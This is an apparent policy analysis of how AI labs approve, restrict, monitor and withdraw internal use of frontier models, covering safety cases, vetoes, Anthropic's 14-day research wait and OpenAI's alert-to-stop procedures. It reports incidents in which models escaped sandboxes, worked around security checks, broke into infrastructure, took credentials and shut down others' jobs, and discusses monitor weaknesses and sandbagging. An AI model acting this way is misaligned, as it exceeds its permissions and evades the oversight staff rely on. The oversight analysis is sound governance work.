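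- To contain the model, engineers secure both the sandbox and the research systems it runs on, and testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses. The company keeps tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, in evaluations and in internal use.
- Monitors should catch nearly all misconduct of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

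Under the operating rules, once the safety case is written, another staff member looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The documents then go to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. The company should also have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a new discovery, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the safety case.

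After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause by experiment, for instance by removing one suspected part of the training to see whether the misconduct disappears. Employees can ask for the raw records and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions when the investigation ends.

The dissenting report is probably the most useful idea here for anyone writing a risk assessment. Its author could assume that the model can hide misconduct, and then check which parts of the case still hold. For Anthropic's August argument, this would have focused the effort where most of the risk may lie.

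These are still guidelines. OpenAI wrote that reviewers *should* have a veto, and IT之家 reports that the company was putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. The guidelines also govern training, not internal use. A training reviewer decides whether it is safe to keep changing a model inside a contained environment, while someone approving internal use has to decide whether a particular checkpoint may act on live code, accounts and computing clusters. A well-contained run could still produce a checkpoint that staff should not connect to live systems, and pausing a run does not stop engineers from using an earlier checkpoint they already have.

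A model used for research can also contribute to training. According to IT之家, the guidelines recommend that staff be able to easily trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its influence. Without such records, a company could later withdraw a model it had approved for research use, but could not undo what the model had contributed.

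### Who signs off

At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

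The other companies divide the work differently. Some of the rules for Google DeepMind and Meta in this table come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Process | Who advises | Who decides | Does it cover internal use? | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk report | Internal reviewers, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, but use can start before the report | Board and trust, only if added risk is central to the argument |
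| OpenAI, training guidelines | Author of the dissenting report | Senior research and safety leaders | No, training runs only | Each senior reviewer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Chief executive or a delegate | Yes, for some agents and checkpoints | Board, which can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Yes, for high-risk deployments once a model reaches a listed level | The council, by withholding approval |
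| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior-level decision-makers | Regular assessment of internal use; approval beforehand is unclear | No separate body named in the 2025 version |

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, which can include internal ones. But the policy does not require the officer's approval before staff first use a model.

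Model 2 was reviewed before staff got access, and it was first deployed only in places with better controls. According to thezvi, that review was much shorter than the assessment done after the decision to deploy, consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders, and relied largely on evidence from older checkpoints. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come before staff get access, though he recognises that this would be expensive.

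Ordinary staff can object too. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all regular staff. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of complaints. These channels are useful protection against rule-breaking, but an employee who thinks a risk rated "low" should have been "medium" is not reporting a breach and has no formal way to stop the model's use.

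The public sees less of the internal debate than it once did. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) named its four authors, and Anthropic published a separate review by two named colleagues. The current policy sends internal comments to the board and the trust but does not require Anthropic to publish them, so outsiders who read the final argument may not learn who disagreed with it. Anthropic also keeps parts of the argument secret. It must acknowledge each redaction, and for its April update on Mythos Preview it asked an internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

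OpenAI's arrangements are likely to change because the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new version could extend the individual veto from training to internal use, which the leadership currently decides on with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

### One decision per model or one report for the company

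A company that assesses each model separately can decide before anyone uses the model, based on evidence about that model. But it can overlook the total risk. If it accepts a 1% risk from each of ten models, and the risks are independent, it has accepted an overall risk of nearly 10% (1 − 0.99^10) without anyone approving that figure. The models also share many safeguards. A weakness in the monitoring affects every model that staff use, but ten separate reviews might each treat it as minor.

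A company-wide report deals with both difficulties. It also allows time for a fuller argument, and reviewers can compare it with the previous one. Its drawback is that new models may be ready between reports. Anthropic tries to cover this gap with its 30-day rule for separate analyses of riskier internal models. Its April update on Mythos Preview, for example, analyzes a single model.

The two can work together if the decision on each model refers back to the last full report. Before staff got Model 2, for example, reviewers could have marked which of the eight claims still held, which needed new evidence, and which had depended on earlier models being weaker. That would take much less time than writing a new report. It would also prevent a company from reusing an old conclusion after the facts behind it had changed, as may have happened with Mythos Preview in February.

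### Absolute risk and added risk

A company can assess how dangerous its models are, or how much danger they add given that its competitors' models already exist. Anthropic calls the second approach marginal risk analysis. Its policy requires it to assess the absolute risk in every report, and to acknowledge any significant risk even if its own contribution is small. If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and still wants to proceed partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

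The argument from added risk has some force for misuse, because withholding a model from customers may achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. The argument is much weaker for internal use. A rival's model does not have permission to change Anthropic's training code, so the harm Model 2 might do there would not have happened without it. The remaining claim is that stopping would leave less careful companies in the lead, which is an argument about the benefits of continuing to compete.

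Judging a model by its added risk also makes it easy for every company to continue. Suppose four companies each impose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. The total is about 3.9%, and any one of them can correctly say that if it stopped, the risk would still be about 3%. If all four accept that reasoning, nobody deals with the 3.9%. Anthropic is aware of this problem and recommends regulating the whole industry. Until such regulation exists, a company should at least consider absolute risk first when deciding on internal use, since that is the part its own safeguards can change.

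Anthropic treats added risk as a reason for more scrutiny. If added risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report, which is their only formal veto in the process. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people who would otherwise decide without the board and the trust may also determine whether the veto applies. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low in absolute terms, so that part of the August report probably did not require their approval.

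### Advice or veto

If safety staff can only advise, the company relies on its executives to listen to them. The advantage is that one person or a small group remains clearly responsible for the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are accountable for the decision to approve Model 2.

Giving each reviewer a veto catches more mistakes than a majority vote but causes more delay. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. The flaw gets through 12.5% of the time if any one of them can block a run, and 50% of the time under a majority vote. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects a safe run 10% of the time, vetoes block about 27% of safe runs and a majority vote blocks fewer than 3%. The real gain in safety is smaller, because the reviewers read the same safety case and can all miss the same flaw. They also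 work for the same company, and a research vice-president who can veto a run usually wants it to succeed.

Mistakenly vetoing a model's internal use does fairly little harm. No customers are waiting, staff can keep working with the previous model, and the company can still give a small group access while it gathers more evidence. A mistaken approval, however, could let a flawed model work on its own successor. This is a reason to give at least one person who is not responsible for the research schedule the power to block a model's first internal use, even if the chief executive still makes the final decision on release.

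## Limiting early use and waiting before research use

Reviewers can approve a new model for only some staff, tools or kinds of work, and extend the approval as they learn more. They can also make staff wait before using the model for certain purposes. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on future ones, and people outside the company immediately began to argue about whether 14 days is long enough to matter.

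### Approving a model with conditions

Limiting the number of early users gives a model fewer chances to do harm before anyone knows how it behaves. Suppose a company has run 3,000 test sessions without a severe failure. The model could still fail severely in one session out of 1,000. If 3,000 employees each run 20 sessions a day, there could be about 60 severe failures on the first day. With 50 employees, there would be about one. The failure rate is the same, but with fewer users the company has time to react to the first failure before many more occur.

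Limiting a model's tools reduces the damage from each failure. A model that can read the training code but not change it cannot directly put a flaw in the next model, even if nobody is watching. For research use, limiting tools probably matters more than limiting the number of users, because a single agent with write access to the training code could do lasting harm. But a model's behavior without tools provides little evidence of how it would behave with them, so a company has to add permissions gradually and check what happens after each step.

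A company can also let staff use the model for safety work before other work. This gives the safety teams a head start, but safety work may not be the least dangerous place to start. Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes holding back effort on safety research. Studying the new model is fairly safe, but relying on it to write or grade safety tests is riskier. An older model that staff understand better could do that work for the first few weeks.

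Anthropic has combined several of these conditions. It kept Mythos Preview out of agentic tools during the 24-hour test, and it first deployed Model 2 only where controls were better. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxed environments during research and began with a limited pilot of its long-running model.

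The company then needs a rule for lifting the limits. It can require evidence, such as a number of sessions without problems under each new permission, so that problems automatically delay the next step. Or it can set a date, as Anthropic's new waiting period does. A date is easier to plan around and harder to dispute, but it may arrive before anyone has learned much.

### Anthropic's 14-day experiment

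On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced an experiment in delaying the research use of new models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model in "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei presented the experiment as one of several voluntary first steps towards rules he would like to see in law.

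Amodei gave two reasons for the delay. It prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next one. It also gives human researchers more time to study the model before it contributes to its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

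The commitment still allows much internal use. During the 14 days, staff may test the new model, use it for safety and security research, and have it write software for customers. They may also keep using any older model for research on future models. The commitment does not prevent Anthropic from releasing the new model to the public during this period.

A two-week wait before research use would not have prevented the incidents in which early versions of Mythos Preview took credentials or shut down other people's jobs, since those could happen in any work with tools. It could still have been useful, because staff would have seen some of that behaviour before giving the model research tasks. If some failures appear only in real use, monitoring the model on other tasks for two weeks is a reasonable way to look for them.

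The wording leaves several points undefined, most importantly when the 14 days begin. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Mythos Preview before the final one. If the wait begins when the final version is ready, staff could use an earlier checkpoint for research weeks before then without breaking the promise as written. If the wait begins with the first usable checkpoint, it could end before the final version exists.

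It is also unclear which models count as advancing the frontier. Anthropic could mean its own frontier or the industry's, and whether a model advances either one may depend on the measure. For example, Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was small on Anthropic's capability index but much larger on CoBench, so someone who looked only at the index might not have made Model 2 wait.

The phrase "aimed at" makes the rule depend on what staff intend. An engineer might use the new model to fix a slow storage system without trying to improve future models, but the fix may speed up the next training run. Repairing practice environments that reward cheating is safety work, but it also makes training more effective. The model could also generate data or grade answers for another purpose in its first week, and a training team could use the results in the third. A strict version of the rule would cover what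 the model produces during the wait as well as what staff use it for.

The commitment specifies no penalty for breaking it and no test that the model must pass by the fourteenth day. Anthropic could keep its promise by leaving the model unused for two weeks, without learning anything about the model.

### Two proposals for a legal wait

Amodei also wants the law to require a longer wait. Under his proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

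The waiting period is meant to limit the use of AI in research without having to define which tasks are acceptable. Companies have used AI for years to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks any company would be unwise to allow. A list of permitted tasks can't easily separate the two, because a long series of routine tasks can add up to most of the work. Under a waiting period, a new model may not do any research tasks until the wait ends, and then it may do any that the company's other rules allow.

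annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a stricter rule in a personal post on 11 November. Nobody could use a checkpoint inside the company for anything beyond safety testing until a set number of days after the developer had filed its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from the exact weights, so the auditor can later check which model the company tested and when the clock started. A legislature would set the wait at 10 days to begin with and might raise it in steps to 90. annawang expects longer waits to become necessary because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear in large groups of agents, in long tasks or in models with memory.

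| Proposal | Length | Start of the wait | Models covered | What staff may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Each model that advances the frontier | Apply it to research on improving future models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Use them to enhance future frontier models |
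| annawang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When the developer files the hash | Model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, above a minimum level | Use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing |

Under this proposal, a developer could keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next stage of training too, but decided against it because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods would also accumulate while training was paused, which could produce a larger jump in capabilities when it resumed.

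The proposal also has an emergency exception. If one model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another that could counter it, the auditor could release that checkpoint early for that purpose only. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

annawang has left some details open, including how quickly that body must act and what the penalty should be if a developer wrongly claims that a model is exempt. The length of the wait is adjustable too, and a rule could require the developer to meet some condition instead of waiting for a date. Another open question is which version starts the clock. It could be the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is "sufficiently similar" to the model the company eventually deploys.

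Under the strictest version of the waiting rule, any change to the weights produces a new hash and restarts the wait. A company that found a flaw on the ninth day of a ten-day wait and trained it away would have to start again, so it would have some reason to leave small flaws alone. If a similar checkpoint is enough, the company can make late repairs, but someone has to judge whether the repaired model still behaves like the one that testers studied.

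### How old the models in research would be

A waiting period makes researchers work with older models. Suppose a company finishes a new model every T days and each one must wait W days before research use. A model is W days old when it becomes available to researchers, and W + T days old when its successor becomes available T days later. The newest model researchers may use is therefore W + T/2 days old on average.

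For an assumed T of 60 days:

| Wait | Average age of the newest model allowed in research |
|---|---|
| None | 30 days |
| 14 days | 44 days |
| 75 days (the middle of the 60-to-90-day range) | 105 days |

A company can partly offset a short wait by finishing models more often. With a 14-day wait and a new model every 32 days, the average age of the newest allowed model returns to 30 days (14 + 16). No schedule can bring the average back to 30 days with a 75-day wait, because the newest allowed model is always at least 75 days old. The formula also overstates the change if the company already tests models before use. If that testing takes five days, a 14-day wait adds only nine.

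How much a wait slows research depends on how much of the work the models do. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development work led by Claude rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August, to 26%. If the rise was steady, researchers using models 14 days older would have had Claude lead about 24% of the work. Assuming that AI works ten times as fast as people, the formula for overall speed in the section on research ability gives a speed-up of 1.28 instead of 1.31, so research would be about 2% slower. A 75-day wait would reduce Claude's share to about 16% and slow research by about a tenth.

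The same wait would have a larger effect once models did most of the research work. If their share of it were 80% and rising by ten points a month, a 14-day wait would cut that share to about 75% and slow research by about 14%. The wait also limits how quickly models can improve over successive generations. If each model must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year. That limit makes no difference while a new model takes months to build, but it would matter a great deal if a model could build its successor in three days.

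Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The comparison fits this later situation better than the present one.

### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated the effect with a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own progress. Lifland reports results for two milestones: a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

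| Wait, kept throughout takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays get longer at later milestones because slower research means new models arrive later, which slows the research that follows. But the delays remain modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

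Lifland calls the assumptions for the longer wait generous. Under them, the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The results for the two milestones are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes both figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

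The model is probably more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. On these figures, a two-week wait for every model would postpone those capabilities considerably more than a single six-week training delay, because the wait recurs with each model and directly affects the work that speeds up progress.

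### Whether 14 days is too short

The harshest criticism came from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay a likely catastrophe by 84 days, less than three months. He adds that six may be a large overestimate.

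This calculation also overstates the delay because it assumes that no progress occurs during the 14 days. In the takeoff model, research continues with older models, and the delay to superintelligence is less than half as long as this calculation gives. For a 60-day wait, the same multiplication gives 360 days, nearly three times the modelled figure. Counting days of waiting as days gained will probably overstate the benefit of a longer wait as well.

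The modelled delays are also much shorter than the extra time Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research.

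Supporters of the 14-day wait value it for other reasons. Reece accepts that the period is short but thinks it would stop a loop in which models improve one another without review. Lifland, who wants a longer wait, calls the modelled effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. A company that has never kept a new model away from its researchers doesn't know which permissions it needs to change, how staff will try to get round them, or what counts as research. A 14-day trial would let it learn these things before a longer wait is urgent.

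Extra testing time is also a good reason to wait, provided that the company uses it. Fourteen days is a large improvement on 24 hours, and testers could run tasks that last several days. But under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, twice the ten business days in a 14-day wait. By that standard, even the first stage of annawang's proposal would be too short for a full evaluation, although it would be long enough for a more careful version of Anthropic's February test.

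Anthropic's six-week training delay provides some evidence that a company can make use of extra time. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, and helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious those issues were.

### The cost of waiting longer

Anthropic's 14-day wait, which may be mainly useful as practice, is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström complains that Amodei will not impose the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay unconditionally.

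*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Suppose Anthropic had a three-month lead and its nearest rival did not wait. According to the modelled delays, a 14-day wait would shorten that lead by about two weeks by the time AI research was fully automated. A wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten it by about two months, leaving about one month. Competition is therefore a weak reason to keep the wait at 14 days rather than 20 or 30, but a much stronger reason for a company to want a law before it accepts a 90-day wait.

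A law covering every domestic company would remove most of this disadvantage, though not the competition with China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

A wait can also interfere with safety research. Under annawang's rule, safety teams could test a new model but could not use it to analyse another model or write better monitoring software until the wait was over. As with other research, this would probably slow their work only a little, because they would still have the previous model. Anthropic avoids the problem by restricting only research aimed at better capabilities. But it then has to decide which projects count as safety research, and its researchers will sometimes have an interest in the answer.

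A company that makes small updates may never have to wait if it compares each one only with the previous version. annawang's rule avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, but Anthropic's commitment does not specify a baseline. The modelled delays assume that every small improvement has to wait, so they would overstate the effect of a rule that small updates could avoid.

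Some of these difficulties would disappear if the government limited computing power instead. In late November, elifland and romeo (2026) compared waits with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They considered caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has long-term and structural benefits. Under the rough formula Kwa used for the pace of progress, halving the computing power for research would slow progress by about 27% (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73), regardless of how much of the research AI does. The 14-day wait would currently slow it by about 2%. But a cap doesn't ensure that people have studied a model before it starts work on the next one.

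### Requiring public release first

Other critics accept a waiting period but object to keeping the model hidden from the public during that time. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring companies to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Companies could take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. Patel thinks the rule would help companies improve alignment, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and keep any one company from gaining too much power.

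Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to build its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. This argument is persuasive when the company doubts the model's honesty or its own monitoring, but less so when the danger comes from customers. An honest model could still be easy for a determined stranger to trick, which is a good reason to keep it from the public but a weaker reason to keep it from staff. And if the public version refuses to do AI research, the company will learn little from 90 days of public use about how the model behaves when it does that work.

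In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton suggests the simpler rule that companies may use only publicly released models for internal research. Using METR's data, he calculates that Anthropic's best internal model averaged about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index between late February and late September 2026. If 1.5 points is about a month of progress, as thezvi estimated, the gap was more than three months, and the rule would have held Anthropic's researchers back slightly longer than Amodei's 90 days would. Brinton acknowledges that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself.

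Both rules would prevent a company from treating a delayed release as a sufficient precaution while its staff use the model freely. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. But the rules would also give companies a strong reason to release models sooner. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. If Anthropic's own research had depended on that release, colleagues as well as customers would have pressed the people improving the classifiers to declare them ready.

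## Watching approved use and withdrawing approval

A model that has passed its tests and completed any waiting period can still behave badly once staff give it real work. Even careful tests miss rare failures, and staff keep finding new uses for a model after the company has approved it. The company therefore has to be able to withdraw approval before the model does something irreversible. The best-documented example of a withdrawal is OpenAI's long-running model, which the company opened to limited internal use in 2026, withdrew and later restored.

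### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI designed the model to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI paused access after limited staff use revealed unwanted actions that its tests had missed. It published its account on 20 July but did not date the pause or the restart. Staff had by then had limited access again for "several weeks", so the restart was probably in June.

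One of the failures involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model working on the contest was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest rules called for entrants to post them publicly. After about an hour, the model found a way out of its sandbox and posted them. Earlier models had given up at that point.

OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm, since it only revealed a better training method for a small model. If the model had published confidential data instead, a pause would also have come after others had seen it.

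In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that judging each action separately was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added monitoring that follows a whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. According to OpenAI, improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also made it behave more safely in real use.

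Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

This is good evidence that the safeguards work better against the failures that inspired them, but it provides much less evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also cautioned that the model might not repeat the same misconduct in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. When nothing goes wrong in a replay, the improved training may have worked, or the model may have acted differently by chance or because the environment was different.

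OpenAI did not publish the number of replays. If there were 20 and the safeguards caught every serious action, they could still miss up to about 14% of serious actions of this kind, by the same reasoning as for clean test sessions. If the model repeated its misconduct in only ten of the 20, only those ten tested the safeguards, and the figure rises to about 26%.

The severity ratings also depended partly on luck. One action the safeguards missed was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out. An early version of Mythos Preview did something similar at Anthropic when it shut down other people's jobs, and Anthropic counted that among its significant incidents. A company deciding whether to restore access should consider the harm an action could have caused as well as the harm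 it did cause when rating its severity.

thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected to the restart. In his view, the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get round restrictions and do little about its willingness to try. He doubts that it escaped its sandbox because it forgot an instruction, and he thinks a model that keeps trying to get round the rules should lose its access permanently, as a person would. He also points out that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier monitoring caught the problems only after the fact.

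OpenAI doesn't report how often the model attempted such things before and after the new training, so its account doesn't settle the dispute. If attempts became rare, thezvi's objection would be much weaker. If they remained as common as before, the company would be relying almost entirely on the monitor, and would need a new one whenever the model improved.

### From an alert to a stop

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

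According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the company did not begin to treat the matter as a security incident until 5 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble.

In August, OpenAI described a stricter procedure. If the monitoring system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Before the earlier breach, staff had apparently let work continue until they had a reason to stop it.

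OpenAI has also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that tracks the models running on its research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, because it acts on the shared service that runs the models. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops too. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it prevents models from running when nobody can stop them.

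An incident on 20 September shows where the time goes in practice. An agent working on a training task gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 gives the times from OpenAI's report:

| Stage | OpenAI's stated target | On 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | 30 minutes after monitoring picks up the activity | Detected within 15 minutes |
| A person starts to check | No separate figure | 3 minutes later |
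| Deciding whether to stop | 30 minutes, for alerts of the highest priority | About 2.5 hours until the work stopped |
| Stopping the output | 35 seconds after the decision | Included in the 2.5 hours |

Almost all the delay came after a person had begun to look at the alert. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave this alert the highest priority or whether Control Room was already in use. Either way, 35 seconds is about 0.4% of two and a half hours, so a faster switch would hardly have helped. Even if the company met all its targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop, which is about as long as the long-running model had needed to get out of its sandbox.

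The 35-second figure also applies to research workloads, such as training, evaluation and data processing. Staff who use an approved model for everyday work run it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and internal systems such as the company's chat and source code. OpenAI monitors all frontier models there too, but it may not have promised to stop them as quickly.

### Who can stop a model, and when it may return

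OpenAI's August procedure gives three teams the duty to pause. More people may notice an alert that way, but each team may also wait for another to act, and the research team has its own reasons to keep the work going. It would be safer to name one person on duty who can stop any internal use without asking the people whose work depends on it. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs partly address the problem by recommending an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert.

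For the long-running model, OpenAI gave some of this authority to users. When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This makes sense for small problems because the user knows the task best, but the user also wants the task finished and may see many false alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains serious misconduct, and the monitor catches 90% of those sessions but wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would then be real, and users would soon learn to click "continue". OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. A second person should probably review the most serious alarms, even when the user is sure nothing is wrong.

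Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. A company that wants to save money or speed up research will be tempted to monitor less, particularly after months without an incident.

A company also needs logs that neither a user nor a model can switch off. Without them, it cannot tell whether an incident was the first of its kind or how far back it must go to repair the damage. If staff can see from the logs that only one kind of task caused trouble, they can stop that kind of task and keep using the model for the rest.

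Restoring access to a model deserves as much care as withdrawing it. Staff who have lost a useful tool will press for its return. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this somewhat hurt its own research. Pressure from staff is a good reason to write down the conditions for restoring access in advance, but OpenAI did not publish a threshold for the long-running model to meet. It reported only that it had tested the new safeguards and concluded that limited access could resume.

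After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed each kind of research job separately, let some resume under new controls and required further changes to others. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

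Resuming work piece by piece limits the harm from a mistake, but the developer still needs a standard for each piece. For the long-running model, OpenAI could have required the safeguards to catch every serious failure in a stated number of replays and in new situations written by people who had not built the safeguards. It could also have required the number of attempts to fall. The new situations matter most, because engineers already know which old failures their safeguards have to catch.

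### Lapses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Failures can also start with the developer. Anthropic switched off the misuse filters on its contractor platforms, and they stayed off for about eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious item in Anthropic's August risk report, ahead of the higher misalignment rating, which got most of the attention. If the exemption had expired each month unless someone renewed it, the company would have had about ten chances to notice that the filters were still off.

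Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company also took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its models. In July, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. The search missed some transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained another incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

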